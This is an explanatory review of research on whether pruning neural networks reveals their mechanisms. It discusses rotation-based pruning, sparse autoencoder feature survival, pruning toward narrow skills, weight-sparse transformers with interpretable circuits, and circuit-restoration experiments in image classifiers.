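A weight connects one input channel to one output channel, but a network can often carry the same information in different channels. Suppose an output is $x_1 + x_2$, so both weights are 1 and removing either would change the output. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives two new channels, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is $\sqrt{2}$ times the first new channel, so the weight on the second is zero and the layer has 50% sparsity, although its function has not changed.

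In general, a rotation is a table $R$ whose transpose undoes it, so

$$
WX = (WR)(R^{T}X)
$$

The network can use the rotated weights $WR$ with the rotated inputs $R^{T}X$ and produce the same outputs. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prepare a language model for pruning. It scores each weight by the square of its Wanda score. A rotation leaves the total of these scores unchanged but can change how that total is distributed among the weights. DenoiseRotator trains the rotation to concentrate the total in as few weights as possible, so that deleting the others changes the outputs less.

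For Llama 3 8B, removing half the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 6.14 to 9.86. When Gu and colleagues rotated the model before pruning, perplexity rose only to 7.82, which avoided more than half the increase. With SparseGPT, rotation lowered perplexity after pruning from 9.57 to 7.60. The rotated model has some advantage because it uses about 0.5 billion extra weights to convert between the coordinates of neighbouring layers. But the original and rotated models compute the same function before pruning, so much of the damage at 50% sparsity must depend on how the weights represent that function.

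The choice of coordinates is partly constrained. Each neuron applies a nonlinear step to its own input, so rotating a group of neurons would usually change the result. DenoiseRotator therefore rotates only the channels that carry information between layers and some channels inside attention. Single neurons may be more natural parts of a network than single channels between layers.

Besides rotating a layer, we can rewrite it by adding units between its inputs and outputs. Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, with a weight of 1 between each input and each output. All 16 connections are equally strong. If we add a unit that sums the inputs and passes the sum to each output, eight connections produce the same outputs. A dense table of weights can therefore have a sparse structure that deleting its entries would not reveal. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*,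 Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to trained language models by approximating a table of weights as the product of two sparse tables. On several tasks, they could reproduce a model's behaviour with fewer active connections than competing methods needed.

### What Wanda avoids

Wanda removes weights without retraining or adjusting the ones that remain, so it cannot give them a new function by changing their values. It ranks the weights once, by a fixed formula, which makes it much less likely to create a function by accident than a search for a mask that performs well. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama 2 70B, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on seven tasks, so the remaining weights must already have been able to do most of what those tasks require.

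Other masks could have worked as well as Wanda's, or better. *SparseSwaps* showed that exchanging some of the weights Wanda keeps for ones it deletes can greatly reduce the error in a layer. Experiments with DenoiseRotator show that Wanda's choice also depends on the coordinates used to represent the model. Rotating a model before pruning leaves the function it computes unchanged, but Wanda then keeps a different half of the weights.

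A part of the network can also change roles while its weights stay the same, because every deletion changes the inputs to later parts. In one of Drori's circuits, a node gave positive values for male names in the original model. After the search switched off other nodes, the same node gave negative values for female names. Drori's method switches off whole nodes, which is more drastic than deleting half the individual weights, but Wanda could have similar but smaller effects.

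### Counting recognisable units

A more direct approach is to look inside a network before and after pruning, as Frankle and Bau did for ResNet-50 with a technique called network dissection. The network is run on images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as a colour, a material or an object. The labelled areas are then compared with the areas where each unit responds strongly. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap between its response area and a concept's labelled area is more than 5% of their combined area.

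Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network. In the last group of layers, which has 2,048 units, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then declined along with accuracy. Pruning never made the network easier to understand, though it should have if the deleted weights had only been obscuring a simpler function.

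The same units also tended to keep the same concepts. After 89% of the weights were pruned, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those responded to the same concept as before, so a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

This is weaker evidence that pruning preserves the original computation than it may seem, because Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to values from early in training and trained them again, so the units learned their concepts a second time. They might have done so because of the surviving connections or because of the early training that both networks shared. Resetting the dense network to the same point and retraining it would help to separate these explanations. If its units kept their concepts as often as the pruned network's did, the choice of surviving connections would not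 explain the result.

### Features that survive

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few of them. These features often match recognisable concepts.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda. They found that sparse autoencoders trained on the original models described the pruned models' activity nearly as well as autoencoders trained on the pruned models themselves. This suggests that the pruned models represent information in much the same way as the originals. It doesn't show that the surviving weights produced those representations alone in the original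 models, because the deleted weights may have strengthened or refined them.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate dictionaries on the dense and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the pruned model's dictionary and each was the other's best match. Features that were rarely active survived much more often than common ones:

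| Model and pruning method | Rarest fifth of features | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% sparsity | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% sparsity | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% sparsity | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are easier to damage because they share their weights with many other features, while rare features rely on more specialised weights.

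Rarely active features may instead match because of how the dictionaries were trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different random starts, only about 1 to 4% of the features matched. The comparisons between dense and pruned models seem to use the same random start for both dictionaries. A rarely active feature gets few training updates and may stay close to its starting value, so it could match its counterpart even if pruning had changed the model completely.

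The second row of the table fits this suspicion. Wanda had raised that Gemma model's perplexity to 34,020, so it could barely predict text, yet almost two-thirds of its rarest features counted as survivors. A fairer test would start the dense and pruned models' dictionaries from different random values, or check how often rare features match between two dictionaries that start from the same values but are trained on unrelated models.

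Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model. They removed the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two groups differed by at most 1.2%. If this is right, we can't tell whether the original model relied on a feature by finding it in the pruned model.

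The measurement may have been too crude to detect a difference. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, minus that feature. In the dense Llama model, the reconstruction missed 36% of the variation in the activity, and this error would change the predictions whichever feature was removed. If the researchers compared those predictions with the unmodified model's, the error could have hidden the effect of removing any single feature.

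### Pruning down to one skill

If pruning can isolate a mechanism, we should be able to prune a network until it has only one skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this on small networks with two separate sets of skills. Each network read a string of ones and zeros. In the simplest tasks, it had to tell whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. A harder task in each set combined three of these simple tasks.

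They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one changed the error on one of the harder tasks, and deleted the ones with the smallest effect. They then trained the network on that task alone for 1,000 more steps. This was too short to learn the task from scratch, so a recovery meant that at least part of the mechanism had survived. Limiting the retraining this way helps answer the worry that retraining rebuilds the whole mechanism.

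When Michaud and colleagues pruned a network as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little training could often restore some of the unwanted skill too, evidently because the two shared neurons. Among networks trained on the same task, the amount of sharing varied with the random initial weights, and pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill in some of them.

Michaud and colleagues separated the skills more reliably by changing the network first. They continued training it on the chosen task with a penalty that pushed all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. Afterwards they could remove more neurons, and the other skill did not come back at any sparsity. But this worked because the penalty had rearranged the computation, so the result is weak evidence of how the original network was organised.

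Researchers tried to prune the language model Llama 3.2 1B so that it kept only the ability to predict Python code. They removed either the parts that scored as least important for Python or parts chosen at random. After a moderate amount of further training, both versions performed about equally well. This suggests that the model has no obvious set of Python neurons, although the importance score may have missed one.

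These experiments removed whole neurons and other large parts, so they cannot rule out that two skills sharing a neuron use different weights. The ranking method was also simple, and Michaud and colleagues point out that a better one might separate the skills more. Even so, performance on a task after pruning and retraining is weak evidence that the surviving parts were responsible for that task in the original network.

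### Networks that are sparse from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the weights sparse during training instead of deleting them afterwards. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

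For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected nodes, that could perform the task with every other node frozen at its average value. Among models that predicted code equally well, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model made the model much worse at the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

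Some of these circuits are small enough to explain completely. The circuit for closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

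Individual weights may also be easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

It is less clear whether dense models compute the same way as sparse ones. A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a simple method for the task exists, but a dense model may use a different one. The larger circuits in dense models may even mean that their computation is spread out in a way that sparse training prevents. Sparse models also cannot replace dense ones in practice, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same performance.

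Gao and colleagues offer evidence for a connection between sparse and dense models. In one circuit, their sparse model decides whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar average, although different mechanisms can produce the same error.

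The other evidence comes from "bridges", which translate the activity of a dense model into that of a sparse one and back. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and its bridges together to match an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests show that the dense model has a usable signal for the same concept as the sparse model, but not that it computes the signal in the same way. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

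Drori's experiments, which used models of this kind, raise a doubt about the sparse circuits too. Drori reproduced the main result on two of three tasks, where most sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, the advantage was weaker and less consistent. Some circuits also left out steps that the full model took. In one sparse model, an attention head picked out the person's name in the sentence, but in the circuit the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names.

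Drori attributes the problem to the method used to search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The search selects for small size and good performance, but a circuit can have both without being faithful to the model.

### The best case for localisation

Pruning can sometimes identify the parts of a network that matter. In the 2015 digit network, the surviving weights were concentrated on the middle of the image, where the digits are. Zhang's study of image classifiers provides stronger evidence that avoids most of the problems above.

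Zhang first searched the dense network for a circuit for each of 100 categories. A circuit was a set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about that category while all other nodes were held at their average values. Zhang then used Wanda to remove 70% of the weights, with no retraining. For each category in turn, Zhang restored some of the deleted weights to see how much of the damage this repaired.

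Restoring weights inside a category's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the probability the network gave to the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights in other categories' circuits, or among random nodes, reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, had fallen from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit. A stricter test compared circuit weights with weights outside the circuit that matched them in layer and Wanda score. Restoring the circuit weights reversed 94% of the drop, while restoring the matched weights reversed 8%.

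The weights whose removal did the harm are in the circuits, which we would not expect if the circuits were only artifacts of the search. Each category therefore seems to depend on a particular part of the network. Wanda's scores could not have identified that part, because restoring the matched weights, which had the same scores, hardly helped.

But this is evidence about circuits in the dense network, and it counts against inferring that network's mechanism from the surviving weights. Wanda had deleted the weights that repaired the damage. Those weights were contributing to the decision, and someone who studied only the pruned network would have missed them.

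The circuits were also fairly large. On average, a circuit contained 15.0% of the dense network's nodes, or about 11,000. After pruning to 70% sparsity and retraining, the average was 15.8% at the same level of fidelity. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights, but that was because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The circuits overlapped with one another about as much as they had before pruning.

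The weights did become more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. On Zhang's measure, modularity doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. But the pruned network's decisions depended on at least as many nodes as before. Zhang proposes that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that developed with all of them available. This would also explain the small circuits in OpenAI's models.
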